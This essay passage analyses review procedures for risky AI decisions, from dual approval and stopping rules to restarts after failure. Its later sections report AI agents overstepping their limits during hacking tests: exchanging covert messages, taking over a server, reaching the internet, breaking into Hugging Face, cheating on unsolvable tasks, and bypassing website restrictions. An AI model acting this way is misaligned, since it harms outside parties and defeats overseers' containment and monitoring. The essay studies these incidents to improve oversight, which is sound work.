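The requirement of separate verification is stricter than the usual practice among nurses of reading doses out to each other. But the two people don't have to be independent in other respects. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says they may work for the same organisation and one of them may be the system's operator.

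Article 14(5) did not yet apply in early December 2026. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date get a further grace period unless their design changes significantly. The article doesn't require two people to approve releasing a model or publishing its weights, so a developer who wants such a rule has to adopt it voluntarily.

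### Waiting periods and release in stages

A waiting period sets a minimum time between a proposal and the decision, or between the decision and the act. It is useful if reviewers have work to do in that time. Anthropic, for example, asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days but may decide before receiving their comments. Barring irreversible steps until the comments arrive would give the reviewers a chance to prevent a mistake.

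The best length for the delay depends on how quickly the reviewers learn. Suppose that each week of testing reveals a third of the remaining bad cases, and that the delay and staff time amount to a loss of 0.25 per week. In the example with a possible loss of 100, the first week prevents an average loss of 1.67, the fifth 0.33 and the sixth 0.22. Because the sixth week prevents less than 0.25, the developer should decide after five weeks of testing. If nobody tests anything during the delay, even the first week is wasted, except perhaps as protection against a hasty decision.

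Releasing a model in stages lets the developer learn from actual use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes piloting from waiting. Both keep the later choice open, but an organisation learns how the technology works in its own operations only if it runs a pilot. The paper also cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the downside is limited and there is a real choice to make later. A staged release with a fixed date for every stage does not meet the second condition.

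Real use also exposes people to harm. Suppose a trial with a twentieth of the users costs 1, detects 80% of bad cases and causes a twentieth of the full loss when the model is bad. Its value is 9.5 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) − 1 = 7.3, slightly less than the 7.5 from a review that catches the same share before anyone uses the model. A trial is worth the extra risk if it can reveal problems that reviewers would miss.

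A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model on its own computers, then let selected researchers test it there, and publish the weights last. Giving the weights to a twentieth of the intended recipients first would hardly reduce the danger, because any of them could publish a copy. But users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards, so a year without incidents is little evidence of what people would do with the weights. Before publishing, the developer should have a red team try to strip the safeguards from a copy and measure what the altered model can do.

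### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A staged release needs rules for when to continue and when to stop. Clinical trials have used such rules for decades. Staff who run a trial may be too hopeful about a treatment to judge early results fairly, so in many trials an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in. The committee can recommend stopping early if the treatment is clearly working or clearly harmful.

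Looking at the data several times raises the risk of a false conclusion, because each look is another chance for a random difference to seem real. When there is no real difference, a trial that tests once at the usual 5% level will still find one 5% of the time. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found in simulations that if researchers stopped at the first result that passed the usual test, this rate exceeded 8% with two looks and 11% with four.

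The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979, which is to demand very strong evidence at first and less as data accumulate. The evidence is measured by z, the observed difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. With K evenly spaced looks, a trial stops at look k if z is at least

c × √(K/k).

For five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, c is about 2.04. The table applies this to an invented trial with 500 patients in each group.

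| Look | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | z | z needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 2.54 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 60 of 200 | 38 of 200 | 2.56 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 90 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| 4 | | | | 2.28 |
| 5 | | | | 2.04 |

At the first look, the drug seems to halve the number of deaths, and the result would be significant in a single ordinary test, which needs a z of 1.96. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, however, the trial continues. By the third look, the difference has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 10, but it is based on three times as many patients and is now convincing enough to stop the trial.

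Other rules would give different results. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the significance levels for two common alternatives. Pocock's rule uses 0.0158 at all five looks, so this trial would have stopped at the first. The Haybittle-Peto rule uses 0.001 until the last look, so the trial would have continued past the third. Researchers must specify the rule before the trial starts, because if they chose it after seeing the data, they could pick the one that gave the result they wanted.

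A committee's recommendation is usually not binding. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, for example, the committee examines the results when half of the outcomes are known, but the trial's steering group makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar relationship with the company's leadership, but a trial has a numerical boundary, written down in advance, which makes the committee's advice harder to ignore quietly.

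An AI developer could set a similar boundary for each stage of a release. Suppose it considers one serious incident per 10,000 sessions acceptable and plans a first stage of 10,000 sessions. Pausing at the fourth incident would needlessly interrupt an acceptable release 2% of the time, but would catch a model with four times the acceptable rate only 57% of the time. Pausing at the third would raise these figures to 8% and 76%. The earlier pause is better if the next stage is irreversible. (These figures assume that incidents occur independently.)

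The comparison with medicine is limited because researchers can count deaths in a trial, but a developer can't wait for several catastrophes to establish a rate. The rule has to use warning signs instead, such as users getting past a safeguard, and nobody knows exactly how well these predict severe harm. The developer should also define what counts as an incident beforehand, because otherwise staff can reclassify a third incident to keep the count below the limit.

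### Why starting and stopping need opposite rules

Clinical trials often make it easier to stop for harm than to declare a benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs describes a planned boundary of z = 2.37 for harm at the first interim analysis, compared with 4.33 for benefit. A similar asymmetry makes sense for a dangerous AI system. Everyone responsible should have to agree before it starts, but any one of them should be able to stop it.

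Suppose that releasing a hosted model gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't, so release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is safe exceeds 99%. Before any review, the odds of safety are 19 to 1, or 95%. Two independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, then examine the model. If both approve, the odds rise to 304 to 1, or 99.7%, which is enough. If they disagree, their judgements cancel out and the chance stays at 95%. The developer should therefore release the model only if both reviewers approve.

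Suppose that both reviewers have approved, the model is running, and pausing it would lose 5 but prevent the larger loss if the model is unsafe. A pause is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 0.5%. After the two approvals, this chance is 0.3%. If one reviewer then sees new evidence of danger, and such alarms are also right 80% of the time, it rises to 1.3%. One reviewer's alarm therefore justifies a pause, although the release required both approvals. If a colleague independently investigates and finds nothing wrong, the chance falls back to 0.3% and the model can resume.

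Letting one person act alone also saves time, and only one person may have noticed the danger. Article 14 of the AI Act has a similar asymmetry. It requires two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. It also requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but doesn't require a second person to approve using it.

Requiring unanimous approval and letting any one member stop a running system both block more safe work as a panel grows. A standard five-member panel refuses most safe proposals under the first rule and may interrupt safe systems just as often under the second. An organisation can reduce these refusals by requiring only two or three approvals from people who have examined different evidence. It can limit the disruption from halts by having someone investigate each one within hours, and it can make clear that nobody will be punished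 for a sincere false alarm.

The asymmetry depends on a pause being safe and causing little disruption. Suddenly switching off a system that controls hospital equipment or a power grid could injure people. The AI Act therefore requires the stop procedure to halt a system "in a safe state". If no such state exists, the organisation needs a fallback, such as handing control to human operators, before it starts the system.

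### When refusal is irreversible too

The case for waiting assumes that a refused or delayed proposal can still go ahead later, but sometimes it can't. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the damage from warming that happens while governments wait for better science can't be undone either. OpenAI's argument that defenders need capable models before attackers get them is similar, because releasing a model a month after criminals hack a hospital would not undo the attack.

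The objection is correct, and the calculation can include it. In the example with a possible loss of 100, reviewing first is worth 7.5 and acting now is worth 4.5, so delay is better unless it causes an average loss of more than 3. If the only danger is that the opportunity will disappear, the developer should skip the review only if the chance of this exceeds about 35%. When both acting and waiting can do permanent harm, irreversibility is not a reason to prefer either, and the decision depends on the size and probability of each loss.

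Publishing weights will usually still justify the delay, because a developer can always publish later but can't take back weights it has released. Anyone who claims the decision is urgent should have to say what will be lost, by when, and why a smaller step wouldn't prevent the loss. If defenders need a model to find flaws in their software, for instance, the developer can give them access on its own computers and keep the weights private.

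A refusal can also become permanent through neglect. If the people who wanted the release move to other projects and nobody repeats the tests, a decision meant to last a month can stand for years. Reviewers who refuse or postpone a proposal should therefore set a date to reconsider it and say what evidence would change their verdict.

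## Reviewing decisions without precedent

When a decision has no precedent, an organisation has no comparable records from which to estimate its reviewers' error rates or calculate log-odds weights, so it can't tell how far to trust them. Suppose all five members of the standard panel approve a proposal whose odds of being safe started at 9 to 1. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the odds rise to 9,216 to 1. If each is right only 60% of the time on this unfamiliar kind of proposal, they rise to 68 to 1. The organisation sees the same five approvals in both cases, and the starting odds are also a guess.

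The organisation also can't assume that its reviewers have different blind spots. It can estimate the correlation of their errors only from past cases, and reviewers who made different mistakes on familiar software could all miss a danger that none of them has seen before.

### What exactly is new

Some of the old evidence usually still applies, and how much depends on what is new. Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with one built on a different type of model, so that the system is new but the job is familiar. Past outages still show what damage a coding agent can do, but the old agent's failure rate doesn't apply to the replacement. The company can build a new record fairly quickly by running the replacement on past tasks in a copy of its systems.

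A familiar system can be put to a new use. If the same company lets its old coding agent run the payroll, its engineers will know how the agent tends to behave but may not know which payroll mistakes are serious. Someone who has run a payroll would then be more useful on the panel than another engineer.

New kinds of harm are the most difficult to review because people may not have agreed on what to measure, so existing tests can miss them completely. For example, AI could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards.

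### How AI reviewers judge new research ideas

Research proposals are a useful test of judgement without precedent because a good one suggests something nobody has tried. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

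Baig and colleagues used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored one at least two points above the other. The models had to pick the proposal this researcher preferred. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion suggest that people would make the same choice about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

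Even the 60% could be luck. The accuracy of a model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. But the newer models in the test, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, did not match it.

The models favoured proposals that answered the research question directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This bias matters particularly for oversight because developers write safety cases to answer reviewers' questions, and an AI reviewer might approve a case that answers them neatly even if they were the wrong questions.

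The test measures only agreement with ten researchers, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research.

Researchers did poorly on the unselected cases too, agreeing with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence after discussion, but discussion didn't raise it for their other judgements. A narrow majority on an unfamiliar proposal is therefore weak evidence, whoever is voting.

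If the figures carried over to oversight, an AI reviewer who is right 60% of the time should get a weight of 0.41, compared with 1.21 for a person who is right 77% of the time. I would not count an AI reviewer's approval towards the threshold for accepting an unprecedented proposal until its accuracy is clearly above 60%. AI models can still do work that people can check, such as finding earlier research or pointing out a passage a reviewer has misread.

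### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic has had to decide whether AI is speeding up the company's research enough to require more caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI plausibly explains the increase.

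In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and its reasoning flawed, although it agreed with the company's February Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

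Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August was the first after the company updated the threshold. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the public version Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible.

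From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate was 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks, and 1.1 to 2.9 times when it analysed the data in other ways. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

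On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, so "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

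That week, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### What METR added and what readers couldn't check

The review showed that an uncertain estimate had become a definite public statement. With a central estimate of 1.97 and large uncertainty, the true figure could easily be above or below the threshold of 2. Under OpenAI's practice of treating a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out, this result would have counted as crossing the threshold. A developer should therefore publish the estimate and its range along with the verdict.

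METR's access also helped it distinguish how much AI speeds up staff from how much it speeds up AI progress, which are easy to confuse. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains how this could fit with progress that is only twice as fast. Progress also depends on computing power for training, which AI hasn't sped up, so for progress to double, software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy discoveries run out. These assumptions are rough, but they show why a threshold for a new kind of harm must specify exactly what to measure.

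Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are missing too. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but must take METR's word on whether AI explains it, which is half of the threshold.

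Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a guide to faster AI research would help every competitor. But Anthropic could keep the evidence confidential while showing it to more than one outside group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should want to see the full report. Anthropic could also show the report to a second group of evaluators, who would publish only whether they agree with METR and how confident they are.

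Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Other reviews have had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic allowed it to be published without redactions. Still, if a company can suppress unfavourable reviews, a favourable one is weaker evidence.

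### Scoring experts on known answers

The acceleration surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Until the outcome of an unprecedented question is known, an organisation can score experts only on related questions that already have answers. In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known method for doing this.

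Experts answer each question with three numbers. They give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. About ten of the questions are test questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the actual ones, the discrepancy is

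I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

For a perfectly calibrated expert who answers N test questions, 2 × N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The organiser uses this distribution to calculate the real expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

Suppose two experts each give a low, middle and high value for ten test questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the low value, four fall between low and middle, five fall between middle and high, and none fall above the high value. This expert scores 0.68. The second expert is overconfident and scores 0.002, because three true answers fall below the low value, two fall between low and middle, two fall between middle and high, and three fall above the high value.

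The method multiplies this score by another for how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ones. Even if the overconfident expert scored twice as high for narrowness, the first expert would get nearly 190 times the weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. The organiser then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

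In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Its weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test to pass. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest, the weights still did better in 26 studies on a combined measure of calibration and narrowness. If the weights had no advantage, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, on 14 studies, found no significant advantage.

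The gain in the 2017 check came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weights. However, calibration on the unseen questions was about a quarter lower. An overconfident range can hide the rare disaster that safety reviewers are worried about, so an organisation may reasonably prefer to exclude experts who do very badly and weight the rest equally.

An AI developer could test outside experts with questions about its own unpublished results, such as how many of 200 attacks got past an earlier model's safeguards, since the experts couldn't look up the answers. But the more unusual the proposal, the less such questions resemble it. Also, none of the 33 studies concerned oversight of AI.

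### A provisional verdict

Suppose a developer must decide whether AI agents may design and start training experiments for its next model without a researcher approving each one. The panel first records what is new about the decision. The developer has used the same agents for other work, so the main uncertainty is whether research could move faster than staff can follow.

Each reviewer then writes a separate verdict with reasons. Reviewers also predict ranges for a few outcomes that staff can measure later, such as how many experiments in 1,000 will exceed their limit on computing power. Even poor ranges are useful, because the company can score them against the results and will have a record for the next decision of this kind.

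The panel should include at least two outside experts who see the full evidence and write down their judgements before learning what the staff think. Anthropic bars its required outside reviewers from having a financial stake in the company, which is a sensible minimum. At least one of the outside experts should also not depend on the developer for future access.

When the reviewers meet, they should record why they disagree as well as how they vote. Baig and colleagues classified the disagreements between their researchers, and the most common causes call for different responses.

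| Cause of disagreement | Share | What a panel can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% | Name an observation that would settle it |
| Different priorities | 21% | Give both views to the person accountable for the decision |
| One reviewer misread the proposal | 17% | Reread it and revise the verdict |
| One reviewer didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Share the work with everyone |
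| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Ask the sponsors to rewrite it |

If the panel approves, its verdict should be provisional. It might allow 300 experiments over 60 days, after which the permission ends unless the panel renews it. Automatic renewal would make the approval permanent in practice. The panel should also name observations that would reopen the decision sooner, such as an agent using a computer outside its allocation or researchers being unable to explain why it ran an experiment. A particular person has to watch for each of these.

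Any numerical trigger needs a method of calculation that is fixed in advance. METR's alternative analyses of one benchmark index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that chose its method afterwards could report a figure above or below 2, whichever it preferred.

Sixty days without trouble are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each experiment independently had a 1% chance of causing a serious problem, 300 experiments would pass without one only 5% of the time. If the chance were one in 1,000, this would happen 74% of the time. The panel can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. That may be low enough when the problem is wasted computing power, but not when it is a break-in at another company.

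The expiry date should also depend on how fast the technology is changing. If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month permission covers as much change as a one-year permission used to. An expiry date helps only while someone can still stop the activity.

Frequent renewals take time, and approving them can become a habit. To make each renewal more useful, the panel can first compare the reviewers' earlier ranges with the actual results. After several renewals, the company may have enough comparable cases to treat the decision as routine, provided mistakes have proved easy to undo.

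## Reviewing a decision after it has failed

Reviewers of a failed decision have a result to consider, which they lack when a decision is unprecedented. They can easily conclude too much or too little from it. If engineers approve a code change with a 2% chance of a short outage because its benefits far outweigh that risk, they have decided well even if the outage happens. But the failure is still evidence against the procedure that approved the change, because bad procedures let through more failures than good ones.

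### What one failure shows

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with their results. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with heart surgery that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived, although they knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that study with 692 people and found the same bias.

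Outcome bias leads people to blame reviewers who took a reasonable risk that ended in disaster, and to excuse reviewers who approved something reckless that happened to end well. An organisation can partly correct for this bias by giving the original file to people who don't know what happened, mixed in with files from decisions that turned out well. If they approve it too, the evidence was probably misleading and replacing the reviewers won't help much. If they refuse it, the original review probably went wrong somewhere.

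A failure should also change how much the organisation trusts its panel. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its five reviewers judge independently, like the standard panel, and a 20% chance that they share one judgement in 40% of cases. The panel then approves an unsafe proposal by majority vote. Independent reviewers would approve 5.8% of unsafe proposals, and reviewers who sometimes share a judgement would approve 11.5%. The probability that the reviewers are independent therefore falls from 80% to about 67%.

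If the vote was unanimous, the two rates are 0.03% and 8%, and the chance that the reviewers are independent falls below 2%. The example allows for only two kinds of panel, so a conclusion about a real panel would be less certain. Still, how the reviewers voted can be much more informative than the fact that they were wrong.

### Why people keep backing a failing choice

The people who approved a decision are badly placed to judge whether it should continue. Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played a company's financial vice president. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. They all then saw whether the chosen division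 had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the chosen division an average of $13.1 million. The other three groups gave it between $8.4 million and $9.2 million. Staw argued that people invest more to justify their earlier choice.

A 2012 meta-analysis of decades of research by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people responsible for the first decision escalated their commitment more on average. Individual results are less consistent. Białek and others failed to replicate Staw's experiment in 2021, and a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which tested whether changing who is responsible helps, had mixed results.

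Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others offered a different explanation in 2009. The students Staw made responsible for the first decision had picked the division they preferred, while many of the others were given a choice they would not have made. When the researchers compared only people who preferred the same option, responsibility no longer made a difference. If they are right, a new reviewer who would have approved the proposal may defend it as stubbornly as the original reviewers. An original panel member who voted to refuse it may then be more useful than a newcomer who likes it, though the panel member may be too attached to the refusal.

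Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Neither better information nor stopping rules that the executives set themselves at launch did much to reduce their bias towards continuing. The most effective remedies were a stopping rule that somebody else had fixed in advance and a new decision maker for the choice to stop or continue. These experiments were about products, so they don't show how large the benefit would be in a safety review, but they do suggest that giving the original reviewers a more detailed incident report is not enough.

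### How NASA came to accept falling foam

An entire organisation can also get used to a fault. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing. NASA required that the tank shed no debris that could damage the shuttle. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images.

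Each time a shuttle landed safely, managers became more confident that foam was a maintenance problem and not a danger to the crew. In October 2002, two flights before the accident, a large piece hit one of the booster rockets. Managers assigned someone to study the problem but kept flying in the meantime.

The safe landings were weak evidence that foam strikes were harmless. If foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle each time it came off, there would be a 52% chance that 65 such flights would all land safely. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers turned them down. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe.

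The board recommended an independent technical authority to take this decision away from the people responsible for the flight schedule. The authority would control the technical requirements, and it alone could grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends across flights and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

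Each of these powers addresses one way that foam loss had come to be treated as normal. Previously, the shuttle programme could grant itself an exception, label the result a minor problem and cite the exception at the next launch. An AI developer has the same weakness if the team that runs a test can also waive the test's containment rules.

Decision-makers can overrule independent advice. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against a shuttle launch because of the remaining foam risk. The agency's administrator overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely, but that does not prove the administrator was right, just as earlier safe landings had not proved that foam was harmless.

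### OpenAI's restart on 7 July

The break-in at Hugging Face followed a failure that OpenAI had already reviewed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
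|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was leaving messages for others, and agents had reached the internet | The leaders who handled the July failure did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared server | Staff took the server offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
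| 7 July | No new finding reported | The company resumed the tests |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new way to exchange messages. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The restart on 7 July was therefore wrongly approved after the same decision had already failed, and OpenAI does not name who approved it.

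The evidence for the restart was mainly that staff had closed the routes they knew about. But the agents then found a previously unknown flaw in the same server. Staff had also left other causes in place. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, so rebuilding the server did not remove habits the model might have learned. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, which suggests that many agents looked for a way to cheat because they could not find a legitimate solution.

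Different people at OpenAI held the facts that could have changed the decision. One team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand what the messages meant. This resembles a hidden profile, and a larger panel with the same briefing would probably have made the same mistake. There is no evidence that anyone was trying to defend an earlier choice, and the missing information is enough to explain the restart. Escalation of commitment should therefore not be the default diagnosis whenever an organisation repeats a mistake.

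### The restarts after the break-in

OpenAI was more cautious the second time. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused the riskiest research uses of its leading models, then reviewed each use separately to decide whether it could resume. It gave priority to safety research. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it.

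On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. It announced this on 1 September and said new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reported a test, based on the incident, that gave models the hardest hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

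This was a good kind of test because a model with the original fault would often fail it. But it tested Astra's behaviour, and the restarted run was meant to produce later versions, which might behave differently after further training. The result could therefore support a restart only if the run itself was also monitored, which OpenAI required. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, staff had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitors they used in their investigation, and success on a known incident is only weak evidence about a new one.

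OpenAI did not name who approved the August restart either. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the incident review, and the technical report adds that the planned fixes went through the company's safety governance processes. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement whether the committee or the Safety Advisory Group could have blocked the restart. OpenAI did acknowledge the gap in its rules and is now specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

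A new rule for the most severe alerts also shifts the burden of proof. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have been expected to pause the test, because the alert was correct.

The outside investigators could give an independent account of why the agents joined the attack, but not of whether it was safe to restart. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 records of what agents did, almost all from 7 to 13 July. The May and June warnings were outside that period. The two organisations' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness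 of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

METR called for deeper investigations soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones. Ideally, it wanted independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

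### Anthropic's pauses and its October report

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and left internet access open by mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models, both its own and those run by outside partners. By 31 August both had resumed. For the internal tests, Anthropic had added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person, and had moved the riskiest tests to stronger isolation. It had also searched recent test records and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolated environments, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used and was still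 correcting them. Outside partners had to follow new rules, such as confirming before a test that its tasks can be solved.

Anthropic explained its evidence for restarting in some detail, but did not say who judged it sufficient. A reader can't tell whether anyone outside the teams that run the tests had to agree.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites in some cases and worked around restrictions on access to data in others. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

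Cutting internet access was a stronger response than the August measures. The August rules for hacking tests had allowed internet access in some cases, provided that evaluators could reliably detect and halt a model that went too far. Without live access, a model being tested can't reach a real website even if the monitoring fails. But Anthropic also learns less about how Claude behaves on the real internet, where its customers use it.

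Restoring live access would mean approving a decision that has already failed once. A reasonable condition would be that Claude stops when it meets restrictions on copies of real websites, including kinds of restriction that were not in the October cases.

### A procedure for restarting

The first step is to stop the activity that failed, along with anything that depends on the same safeguard. Staff should be able to do this without first explaining what went wrong. They should preserve the records before repairing anything, because repairs can destroy evidence.

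Investigators then look for the cause, which often includes more than the last failure. They should ask why the system attempted the harmful action, why the safeguards failed to stop it and why earlier warnings did not lead to a halt. Anyone who saw a warning should report it directly to the investigators rather than rely on a manager to pass it on.

Where possible, investigators should test their explanation. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating had contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks, and the model then attacked outside systems in simulations. Before that training, the same model had not misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the actual incidents.

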